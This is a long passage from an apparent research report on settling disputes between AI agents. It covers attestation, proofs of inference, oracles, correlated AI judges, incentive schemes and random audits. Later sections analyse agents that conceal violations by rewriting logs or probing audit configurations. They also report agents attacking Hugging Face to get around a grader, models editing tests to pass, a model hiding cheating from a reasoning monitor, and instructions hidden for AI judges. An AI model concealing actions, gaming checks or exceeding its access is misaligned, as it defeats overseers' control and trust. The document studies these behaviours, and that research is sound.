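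The seller also needs evidence that the machine is in such a building. Chuang and colleagues report that users of TEEs have begun to adopt location checks and lists of approved processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a protected virtual machine runs in a known data centre. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, found that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement from Google for machines with TDX or SEV-SNP. Without that endorsement, the attestation does not show whether the processor is in a guarded data centre or on somebody's workbench.

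### Mathematical proofs that a model produced an answer

Cryptography lets people check a computation without trusting any hardware. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It later supplies a mathematical proof that a model with those weights produced a given output from a given input. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

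For years, proving a large model's run took too much computation to be practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In April 2026, Bicakci still called such proofs prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. But in *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If an agent made 50 such calls to handle an order, proving them would cost about $3.20, which is affordable for a $12,000 order but not for every routine task.

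Sable has other drawbacks. The operator has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and its most likely next token matched the original's at 86% of positions. Each proof is about 135 megabytes and takes about 19 seconds to check. The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and Solberg says it works on a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers one token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a proving time about 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial setup takes to process the same input.

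Song proposes to reduce the work of proving by covering only a random sample of the computation, which also lets the operator keep its normal model. At the default settings, an answer could pass even if almost half of its generated tokens broke the rules. The check can catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it would miss a single changed token, which can turn "keep the order" into "cancel the order". Lowering the limit on rule-breaking tokens to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much work and would still miss that change.

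| Point of comparison | Attestation by a TEE | Cryptographic proof of a model's output |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any program in the TEE, including the harness and the logger | In the systems above, only the model |
| Whom one must still trust | The chipmaker, whoever has the machine in hand, and an auditor if the program is secret | Nobody for the computation itself, if the cryptography and the checking software are sound |
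| Reported extra time | 25% to 38% in Proof-of-Guardrail | 41 to 50 times the model's running time in Sable |
| Whether the seller received the message | Only if the logger recorded the seller's reply | No |
| Whether the inputs were true | No | No |
| Whether the model behaved well | No | No |

The main advantage of a cryptographic proof over a TEE is that a buyer with basic tools and 1,000 dollars cannot forge it. In the cancelled-order dispute, however, the proof covers the least important part. Like a model provider's copy of the call, it could show that the buyer's model wrote a cancellation but not that the harness sent it. Song also states that the proposed system does not guarantee that outside tools' outputs are true.

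Such a proof also does not by itself show when the model ran. The buyer could give the model the same information the next morning, get a genuine cancellation and prove that it came from the committed model. To rule this out, the buyer would have to lodge a hash of the model's output with an outside party at 14:02, when it could just as well lodge the cancellation itself.

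## What if the disputed fact lies outside the computers, or both sides can shape the evidence?

Suppose the two firms had used a cancellation center, so nobody disputes that the cancellation arrived at 14:02. The seller now claims that the goods had left the warehouse at 13:55, in which case the buyer owes 12,000 dollars. The agents' messages can't settle this, because a lorry leaving the yard doesn't produce a signed message. They also can't show whether a translation was good, or how much a late delivery cost a customer. Even a perfect record of every message contains only claims about such facts.

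### The oracle problem

An oracle is a person, device or procedure that reports a fact from outside a computer system to that system. The system cannot check the report against the world, which computer scientists call the "oracle problem". Proving where a report came from does not prove that it is true. Allen and colleagues note that a trustworthy source is often a good sign that its data are right, but this helps little when the source is the seller's own warehouse system.

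| Oracle | What it could report about the order | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | When a tagged pallet passed the warehouse gate | Someone carries the tag out without the goods |
| Named expert | Whether the goods were still there, or matched the order | The expert errs, takes a bribe or arrives too late |
| Several reporters | The departure time, according to the haulier, a gate guard and a neighbour | All of them copy one false source |
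| Vote backed by deposits | Which side's evidence a group of strangers finds more convincing | Voters follow each other, or have money on the outcome |

A sensor is cheap and gives an exact time, but it can't measure the quality of a translation, and it sits on the seller's premises. Experts and voters can judge quality, but they cost more and are more prone to error.

### How much three witnesses are worth

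If three witnesses each give the right answer 90% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases all three rely on one false source. The haulier, the guard and the neighbour might each have taken the departure time from the seller's dispatch note. The majority is wrong in all of those cases, so it is right only 0.95 × 97.2% = 92.3% of the time.

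More witnesses barely help. Five would be right 94.2% of the time, and no number could get above 95%. Unanimous answers are also much weaker evidence than they seem. When three witnesses err independently, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases, but with the shared source it is wrong about once in 15. A judge should therefore ask each witness how they know before counting how many agree.

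### AI judges that make the same mistakes

A marketplace that wants cheap verdicts on the quality of work might ask several AI models and take the majority. How much this helps depends on how often the models err together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same cases. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry roughly as much information as

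*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers where the better answer was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single model, while three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98%.

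Judges built on the same model share errors too. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from one Qwen model, changing only the random starting point of the training, and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Buying from different companies does not solve this. On the same 400 pairs, leading models from different companies had about the same correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models from Google (0.40).

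*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this pattern in a comparison of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

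AI panels can be wrong even when they are unanimous. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. On 1,000 items, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes and did no better than its best member. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 (9%). They were older models, such as GPT-4o. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

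Choosing judges only for their differences can also make a panel less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models from different companies.

These experiments measure errors of judgement, but in a dispute the judges would also all read the same file. If the seller's dispatch note is false, a panel of models with unrelated errors could still all be wrong. A second source of evidence would usually be a better use of money than a fourth judge.

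### Paying for truth that nobody can check

Reporters need a reason to be careful and honest. A weather forecaster's client can compare the forecast with the weather and pay accordingly, but often nobody learns for certain whether a product was good. In such cases, peer prediction can be used to set each reporter's pay by comparing the reports with each other.

Paying people for agreeing with each other doesn't ensure honest reports, as an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows. Half of all products are good and half are poor. A good product pleases 85% of its users and a poor one 45%, so 65% of users are pleased overall. A disappointed user should think less of the product, but the next user still has a 54% chance of being pleased. If the disappointed user were paid for matching the next user's report, she would do best to say she was pleased.

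Their method treats her report as a forecast instead:

1. The user tells an organiser whether she was pleased or disappointed.
2. The organiser works out how likely another user is to report being pleased. The answer is 71% if she said she was pleased and 54% if she said she was disappointed.
3. The other user reports, and the first user's score is the logarithm of the probability that the organiser had given to that report.

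If she was disappointed and the other user is honest, an honest report earns her on average 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69. Pretending to be pleased earns her 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75, so she earns more by being honest. The organiser can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive without changing which report pays best.

Honesty is a user's best strategy only if the other user is honest too. If everyone always says "pleased", each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest, and nobody has to try the product. Anyone who reported disappointment while the rest said "pleased" would score ln 0.54 = −0.62, so nobody has a reason to change their report. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium.

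Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the profit from always giving the same answer by having reporters judge many items. Their scheme pays reporters for agreeing on the same item, minus the agreement expected from how often each reporter gives each answer. Suppose two inspectors check a long series of deliveries, half of them faulty, and each is right 90% of the time. They agree on 82% of deliveries. Their reports on different deliveries would match 50% of the time, so honest work earns 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Inspectors who always say "fine" agree 100% of the time on both the same delivery and different ones, so they earn nothing.

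In their model, no equilibrium pays better than working hard and reporting honestly. They also prove that if each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted reporter, honest work is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the organiser doesn't know who the trusted reporters are. Without a trusted reporter, inspectors could swap the words "fine" and "faulty" in every report and earn just as much. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, a 2016 paper, proves that a large class of payment schemes can't pay strictly more for truthful reports than for reports relabelled in this way.

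Real inspectors may also share a cue that the model leaves out. If both leave the boxes unopened and say "fine" whenever the order number is even, they agree on every delivery, while the expected agreement is only 50%. Each earns 0.50, more than for honest work.

Later designs have reduced the problem. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) sets the payments so that the truthful equilibrium pays more than any other when there are two possible answers and the setting is symmetric. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), everyone giving the same empty report is still an equilibrium, but it pays only the first reporter.

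Bribes are a harder problem, and Miller and colleagues suggest choosing reviewers at random, keeping them anonymous, and multiplying the payments until honesty is worth more than the bribe. In their example, a disappointed user gains less than 0.07 points by being honest, so payments must exceed 14,000 dollars per point to outweigh a bribe of 1,000 dollars. The pay of an honest user who was pleased could then vary by over 12,000 dollars, the price of the whole cancelled order, depending on what another user said. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to a supplier with thousands of small customers than to one large dispute.

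### Votes backed by deposits

Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, passes disputed outcomes to a service called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer, which stands unless somebody puts down a deposit to challenge it. If the challenges continue, holders of UMA's tokens cast one vote per token, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty. Kleros, an arbitration service with a similar design, draws a small jury at random from people who have deposited its tokens.

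Nobody checks the votes against the truth. The penalty gives voters a reason to choose whatever they expect the others to choose, which is the truth only if they all expect each other to look for it. A large majority may therefore show only that voters predicted each other well.

The vote is safe from a rational attacker only if corrupting it costs more than the attacker gains from the false answer. That cost can be much smaller than the value of the tokens in the vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest voters hold tokens worth 10 million dollars, so an attacker needs slightly more than that to outvote them. The attacker can sell the tokens afterwards, and the honest minority pays the penalty. If news of the attack cuts the token's price by a fifth, the attack costs about 2 million dollars and is profitable for anyone who stands to win more than that on the bet.

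Bribery could cost even less. An attacker can promise to compensate anyone who votes for the false answer and loses. If enough voters believe the promise, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing.

The voters may also have a stake in the outcome. A Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of votes, published in Mint as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. Nothing in the rules prevents this. The analysis also found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*, a single actor used 25% of the voting power in March 2025 to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way.

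The foundation behind UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from traders who had lost. A voter who bet on contracts while helping to decide them argued that voters with no money at stake spend at most five minutes on a case. He may be right, since it is often hard to find a witness who is both knowledgeable and independent.

### Rulings about words

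One disputed ruling concerned whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a cease-fire. Israel agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government, and holders of 87% of the voting tokens decided that it covered Hezbollah. Mint reports that millions of dollars depended on the ruling, including $567 from a Canadian who had read the rules closely and concluded the opposite. He appealed to the token holders without success.

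In another contract, traders bet on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about 2.5 million dollars between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Crypto Valley Journal reports a trading volume of over 60 million dollars, while Frances, in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*, reports over 80 million. Polymarket said the answer was "No" because nobody had confirmed the sale before the deadline. Challengers forced a vote, and while it was still open, the price of a "Yes" contract that would pay one dollar fell below one cent.

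Everybody agreed that the sale had taken place in May, but they disagreed about whether the contract was about the sale or its confirmation. Frances reports that Polymarket added a note on this point only after the argument had begun. Disputes over wording can involve far larger sums. In June 2026, Dina, in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, described a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" peace deal.

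These disputes are all failures of what Zhao calls the decision rule, which the parties should agree on before anyone looks at the evidence. Better evidence would not have resolved any of them. The cancelled order needs an equally careful rule, since "the goods leave the warehouse" could mean when a lorry passes the gate, when a scanner records it, or when the seller tells the buyer.

### What ERC-8004 leaves open

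Agents can already request outside verdicts through *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. According to OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, it went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. The standard has registries for agents' identities, customer feedback, and validation, meaning checks of an agent's work by someone else.

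In a later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the agent's owner or operator requests validation by naming a validator and pointing to a file with the inputs and outputs to check. The validator answers with a score from 0 to 100. The request and the score stay on the blockchain, where anyone can look them up.

That leaves the questions that matter most in a dispute to others:

- The agent's own side picks the validator, which could be a friend or another company it owns. A counterparty can't file a request about someone else's agent.
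- The agent's side also supplies the file. A validator who re-runs a calculation on false inputs will confirm the result.
- The standard doesn't define what a score of 80 means or when a validator must answer. The validator can also answer again later with a different score.
- Rewards for good validators and penalties for bad ones are outside its scope.

Counterparties can work around some of this by agreeing on a validator in advance. In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, a participant suggests that a buyer could deposit the price of a job and release it once a group of voters, or a third party that both sides trust, accepts the result. Another suggestion is to release the money automatically unless the buyer objects in time. Neither arrangement would establish when a lorry left a warehouse unless the validator had seen it leave.

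### When each side pays to tilt the evidence

Even an honest oracle often depends on material from the two firms. After a delivery of damaged goods, the buyer can photograph the worst boxes, and the seller can hire a surveyor likely to favor its side. If an AI judge will read the file, either firm could hide instructions to the judge in a document.

Economists study this as costly falsification. In 1989, Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg analysed contracts in which one party can misreport an outcome, but only at a cost. If lying is free, as it is for a firm editing its own log, others learn nothing from an interested party's report. A cost limits how far the report can differ from the truth.

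A simple model with invented numbers shows what happens when both sides slant the evidence. Suppose the seller must pay the buyer compensation equal to the estimated damage, and either firm can shift the estimate by *x* dollars at a cost of *x*² / (2*k*), where *k* is larger for firms that are better at slanting evidence. Each further dollar of shift is worth one dollar to the firm and costs *x* / *k*, so the firm stops at *x* = *k*. If *k* is 1,000 for both firms, the buyer pushes the estimate up by 1,000 dollars and the seller pushes it down by 1,000. The shifts cancel and the estimate is right, but each firm has wasted 500 dollars. If the seller's *k* is 3,000 instead, the estimate is 2,000 dollars too low. A judge who knew how good each firm was at slanting evidence could correct for this, but judges rarely know that.

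Lowering the stakes reduces slanting. If the seller has to pay only half of the estimated damage, each firm slants the evidence half as much and spends a quarter as much doing it, but the buyer bears half of any real loss. The contract can instead make slanting more expensive, for example by letting a surveyor choose which boxes to open.

### When both sides want the same false record

These arrangements work better when the two sides want different answers. Sometimes both gain from the same falsehood and a third party loses. Suppose a buyer hires a supplier's agent to book lorries. Nine lorries come, but the supplier and the haulier both record ten and split the 1,000-dollar price of the tenth. The buyer, who pays the bill, sees two matching logs.

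The supplier's staff need not be involved. If an agent's instructions reward it for completed bookings, it might accept a false count from the haulier's agent because both agents would then appear to have done their jobs.

| Remedy | Why it fails when the supplier and the haulier collude |
|---|---|
| Comparing the two logs | Both contain the same false lorry |
| A receipt from the service | The haulier signs for the lorry that never came |
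| A shared log with witnesses | It preserves the false entry and its time |
| Attested software | It accurately records a false message |
| A fine that one pays to the other | They can refund it in private |
| Evidence from opposing sides | Both push it in the same direction |

Records from before the dispute are more useful, especially if somebody outside the scheme made them for another purpose. The buyer's gate camera would show nine lorries, and the unloading crew's time sheets would show nine shifts. The colluders would have to know about each record and falsify it. If they planned the fraud from the start, they could send an empty tenth lorry past the camera, but that would cut into their profit.

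Random selection makes it harder to bribe a witness in advance. Suppose the buyer draws inspectors from a pool of 100, of whom ten would take a bribe. A fixed inspector whom the haulier recommended may well be one of the ten. If three inspectors are drawn at random, the chance that two or more would take a bribe is only about 2.6%. Someone other than the supplier and the haulier has to make the draw, and the inspectors should do their work before anyone can find out who they are. Votes open to every token holder lack this protection, because the people with most to gain can always take part.

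The buyer can also offer a reward to whichever colluder exposes the other, but it has to exceed what that colluder expects to gain from continuing the fraud. If the supplier and the haulier each gain 500 dollars from one false lorry, a reward of 800 dollars could be enough when they plan to do it only once. If they expect to repeat the fraud every week for ten weeks, the reward has to exceed 5,000 dollars.

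A large reward creates a new opportunity for fraud. If the informer receives 6,000 dollars and the other firm pays a fine of only 4,000, the two can stage a false booking, report it and share the 2,000 difference. The fine therefore has to be at least as large as the reward, and the buyer should collect it from a deposit in case the guilty firm can't pay. The informer should also have to produce proof, such as the messages in which the two agreed to split the money, or the reward will attract false accusations.

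Such offers are better made to people and firms than to the agents, since investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face found no agent that reported the others.

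## Does the prospect of an audit deter an agent that can hide its actions?

A buyer that inspects one delivery in twenty may keep its haulier honest, because the haulier doesn't know which delivery will be inspected. Random audits seem well suited to supervising AI agents, which take far more actions than anyone can check, but an inspector can only punish what the evidence shows. An agent that can rewrite its own log may leave no evidence of what it did.

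### When rare checks are enough

The classical result comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an economic analysis of crime first published in 1968. If an offence brings a gain *G*, and the offender faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*, the offence does not pay when

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 1,000, a 1% chance of an audit is enough to deter the agent. Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits needed. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that Becker counted the cost of enforcement as well as the cost of crime. The best policy therefore sets the probability and severity of punishment together, and tolerates some crime.

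*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) applies a similar condition to audits of a random sample of a firm's records. A firm caught cheating forfeits its gain *G* and loses a further *R*, so cheating has no expected profit when the chance of being caught, *p*, is at least *G* / (*G* + *R*). If the audit has a 10% chance of finding a bad record, *R* must be at least 9 times *G*, and at 5% it must be at least 19 times. The audit deters far less if the firm can secretly repeat it and submit only an attempt that it passed. With five attempts at 10% each, the firm fails only if all five find the bad record, a 1 in 100,000 chance, so *R* would have to be at least 99,999 times *G*.

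In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of "costly state verification", a lender cannot see what a borrower's business earned but can pay to inspect it. In the basic version, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that inspecting such claims at random can be better than inspecting all of them. *Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) argues that delegating work to AI agents creates the same difficulty, since verification is expensive and the person delegating cannot see the intermediate steps.

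### What changes when the agent can conceal

In Townsend's model, an inspection always reveals the truth. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) drops that assumption. It is a theoretical working paper by two economists that has not been peer reviewed and reports no new experiments.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting its command history or working through a part of the system that keeps fewer logs. Concealment itself lowers the agent's payoff, but it also makes an audit less likely to find the violation. The provider, which trains the agent, commits in advance to choosing at random among ways of evaluating it. The provider also writes the agent's objective, including the size of the penalties.

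That last power is what distinguishes the model from older work on crime. People can't pay more than they own, and they demand compensation for taking a job with a risk of ruin. Neither limit applies to a number in a training objective. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent when three conditions hold:

- the evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it;
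- the agent cannot find out before it acts whether an audit will happen;
- the penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

To see how much auditing a given agent requires, let *c* be the cost of some way of concealing and *s* the share of audits that would still find the violation. The agent's net gain per unit of surviving detection is (*G* − *c*) / *s*. The provider has to take the largest value of this across all the ways of concealing, including none, and divide it by the penalty. The result is the audit chance it needs. With invented numbers, a gain of 10 and a penalty of 1,000:

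| What the agent can do | Cost to the agent | Audits that still find the violation | Audit chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| Rewrite part of the log | 4 | 25% | 2.4% |
| Erase all the evidence | 4 | None | No chance is enough |
| Erase all the evidence | 12 | None | 1% |

In the third row, the agent keeps a net gain of 6 whether or not an audit takes place. Even auditing every task with a penalty of a million would not change this. In the fourth row, the agent would lose more by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation, so the 1% audit deters the violation again. A second writer helps in this way, because breaking into another firm's system to remove the evidence is much harder than editing a local file.

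An auditor could also treat missing evidence as a violation. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* does this when a firm can't produce a selected record. As with the missing grants in Zhao's email case, this rule can punish an honest firm that lost a record. If the firm never listed a record, only outside evidence can expose it.

### Why more audits can catch fewer violators

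Stronger auditing makes violations less attractive, but it also gives an agent that still commits them more reason to hide them. Suppose an agent gains 100 from a violation and the penalty is again 1,000. If the agent hides the violation, at a cost of 30, one in ten audits would catch it instead of all of them.

With a 3% audit chance, the agent does not conceal its violations, because its expected penalty is 30 and it would lose 30 by concealing them, even before any penalty. The provider catches 3% of the violations. If the provider raises the audit chance to 5%, the agent's expected loss is 50 without concealment and 35 with it. The agent now conceals its violations, and the provider catches only 0.5% of them. The audit chance has to reach 30% before the provider catches 3% again, and 70% before the agent stops committing violations.

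A provider that saw its catch rate fall from 3% to 0.5% might conclude that its agents had improved. Gans and Holden cite earlier work that found a similar result for human crime, where tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests even as crime rises. They also show that each agent that continues to misbehave can do more harm to third parties. For example, an agent may try to hide its tracks by breaking into a logging system that it would otherwise have left alone.

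### Why rare audits are worth learning about in advance

An agent might also find out which tasks the provider will audit, perhaps by reading a configuration file. Suppose the agent faces the gain of 10, the penalty of 1,000 and a 1% chance of an audit, and that checking whether a task will be audited reduces its payoff by 2. It then breaks the rules only when no audit is coming, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × 10 − 2 = 7.9.

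The penalty does not appear in that sum because the agent never incurs it. To make the search unprofitable, the provider has to lower the chance that the agent finds its task won't be audited. This requires (1 − *p*) × 10 ≤ 2, so the provider must audit at least 80% of tasks, whatever the penalty. The agent gains most from searching when audits are rare, because it will nearly always find that its task won't be audited. The provider can avoid the problem by choosing which tasks to audit after the agent has acted, as long as the evidence lasts until then.

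An agent that can't find out whether it will be audited still acts on how likely it thinks an audit is. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on audits and gaming, notes that deterrence weakens when agents underestimate the audit rate. If an agent believes a 1% chance of audit is 0.5%, deterring it takes a penalty of 2,000 instead of 1,000. The paper also describes an "over-penalization trap" that arises when audits cost money and sometimes accuse the innocent. If one audit in fifty wrongly finds a violation, an honest agent facing a 1% audit chance and a penalty of 1,000 loses an average of 0.2 per task. With a penalty of 100,000, it loses an average of 20 and would do better to refuse the work.

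### Random scoring and dislike of risk

The provider can also randomize the scoring. Suppose an agent's work is equally likely to go to an ordinary evaluator or a strict one. Honest work scores 6 with either. An exploit that only looks like good work scores 10 with the ordinary evaluator and 2 with the strict one. The honest work and the exploit therefore have the same average score of 6, even though only the honest agent did the job.

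Gans and Holden suggest giving the agent an objective that makes it dislike variable scores, so that it prefers the certain 6 from honest work. This doesn't work if the agent can give up 1 unit to conceal the exploit and thereby raise the strict score from 2 to 8. The exploit then brings a net 7 even in the worse case, which is better than 6 however much the agent dislikes risk. If the agent keeps using the exploit, a stronger dislike of risk can also lead it to conceal more.

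### Tasks with no permitted solution

Some tasks cannot be completed within the rules. On such a task, suppose the agent gets 10 for an accepted answer and nothing for stopping, and the worst penalty is losing the 10. Even if audits catch 90% of unauthorised attempts, an attempt that takes no effort is worth 1 on average, so the agent has no reason to stop. Gans and Holden prove that such an attempt is never worse for the agent than stopping, and is strictly better unless detection is certain.

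One remedy is a penalty that takes the agent's payoff below zero. Another is to give credit for stopping, which works when the credit exceeds the value of an unauthorised attempt. In the example, any credit above 1 is enough, but if audits catch only half of the attempts, the credit has to exceed 5. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a difficult but permitted task would then stop too early, because it expects only 4 from trying. Better detection allows a smaller credit, so the agent gives up on fewer permitted tasks.

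An agent that has already broken a rule is a harder case. The provider wants a large fine to deter the first breach, but a small one for agents that stop and report themselves. A single level of leniency may not achieve both. Gans and Holden propose a separate penalty for continuing after the breach. This works only if the agent loses enough by continuing without leaving evidence, and if fines can be as large as the scheme requires.

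Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested real models on tasks of this kind. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In a task on palindromes, for example, the specification required the code to ignore punctuation, but one test required it not to. The agents were instructed to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and they knew their work would be accepted only if it passed every test. Ozer and Nti counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote a solution that passed the faulty test.

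| Model | Episodes with cheating, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 |

They then ran 280 more episodes with all seven models, adding a short instruction that the specification took priority, that the agent should leave a conflicting test failing, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. No agent cheated. This supports giving agents a legitimate way to stop, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving credit for stopping. The instruction also told the agents exactly what to do, so they may simply have followed a clearer order, and the statement that acceptance required passing every test remained in place.

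Ambiguity alone does not explain the earlier cheating. Two AI judges read the 467 episodes in which agents cheated, and agreed that in 97% of them the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 34%, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Agents explained the conflict clearly in only 30% of their final reports. Kimi did so in 70 of its 83 cases, and Gemini never did.

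### How the theory fits the attack on Hugging Face

Gans and Holden use their conditions to explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Many of the agents had already obtained the test's answer strings, or "flags", by unauthorised means. The published description of the test led them to expect a check on whether they had used the intended software flaw. They kept attacking other systems to find ways around this check, which OpenAI's grader did not perform.

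On this reading, the penalty condition failed. The worst the agents expected was disqualification, which meant losing only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so they also had nothing to gain by stopping. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had no credit left to lose. The timing condition failed too, because OpenAI had fixed the grader in advance, which made it worth learning about.

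According to Gans and Holden, the evidence condition held. Evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. This finding is limited because a successful erasure would be the hardest to observe. But it suggests that poor evidence was not the main reason the agents were not deterred.

The explanation relies partly on Wijk and colleagues' view that the agents mostly wanted to understand the scoring. If OpenAI is right that the agents were looking for solutions, learning about the grader mattered less. The point about penalties would still hold, because an agent could gain by finding a solution and lost nothing if it failed. A model fitted to one incident after the event can't show that larger penalties would have prevented it.

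### What counts as a penalty for a model

A fine deters a person who wants to keep the money, whereas a penalty in training lowers the agent's reward, and the training procedure then makes the actions that led to it less likely. The model has to encounter a penalty, or something similar, to learn from it. If an agent breaks a rule 200 times in training and each violation has a 1% chance of being audited, there is a 13% chance that no audit occurs. Common training methods also rescale rewards or limit their influence, so a penalty of 1,000 may not have a hundred times the effect of a penalty of 10.

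Once training ends, a penalty may be only a sentence in the agent's instructions. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty might not change how an agent ranks its actions. They add that concealment may cost the agent nothing when it uses the provider's resources. An agent that spends an hour of computing time rewriting a log does not pay for that hour, so the cost of 4 in the worked example might be zero.

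*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a principal who cannot punish an AI but can test it and hide whether a task is real or a test. An AI with the wrong aims may then reveal itself during a test, or behave well on real tasks because it cannot tell them from tests. This depends on the tests looking real, much as random audits depend on the agent being unable to find out what will be audited.

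A counterparty has even less control over the agent. In the cancelled-order dispute, the seller can't write the objective of the buyer's agent, but it can agree with the buyer on a penalty for false cancellations. If a false cancellation is worth 12,000 dollars to the buyer and the penalty is 120,000, auditing 10% of cancellations is enough, provided that an audit would reveal the truth. If the buyer has only 50,000 dollars to pay with, the audit rate has to rise to 24%. Such a penalty gives the buyer a reason to train and supervise its agent, whether or not the agent itself responds to penalties.

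### Whether models behave differently when they expect an audit

In half of the original episodes, Ozer and Nti also told the agents that a human auditor would review every file change. Across the five models in their registered analysis, the notice appeared to reduce cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses.

The notice affected some models much more than others. In unplanned analyses, it reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75% of episodes. Cheating by Kimi K3, which was added later, fell from 57 of 60 episodes to 26 of 60. DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed, and Gemini cheated every time. Even so, in 35% of all cheating episodes, the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would detect the cheating.

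The models' stated reasons for refusing shortcuts did not predict which models the audit notice would affect. In a separate experiment, Ozer and Nti gave models written dilemmas and asked them to imagine having human impulses. GPT-5.6 gave mainly moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals to take a shortcut and never cited the risk of being caught. DeepSeek and Qwen cited that risk more often. Yet on the programming tasks, the audit notice affected GPT-5.6 but not DeepSeek or Qwen.

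Two other experiments from 2025 suggest that oversight can change behaviour in both ways Gans and Holden describe. Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model continued to cheat but learned to leave those signs out of its reasoning.

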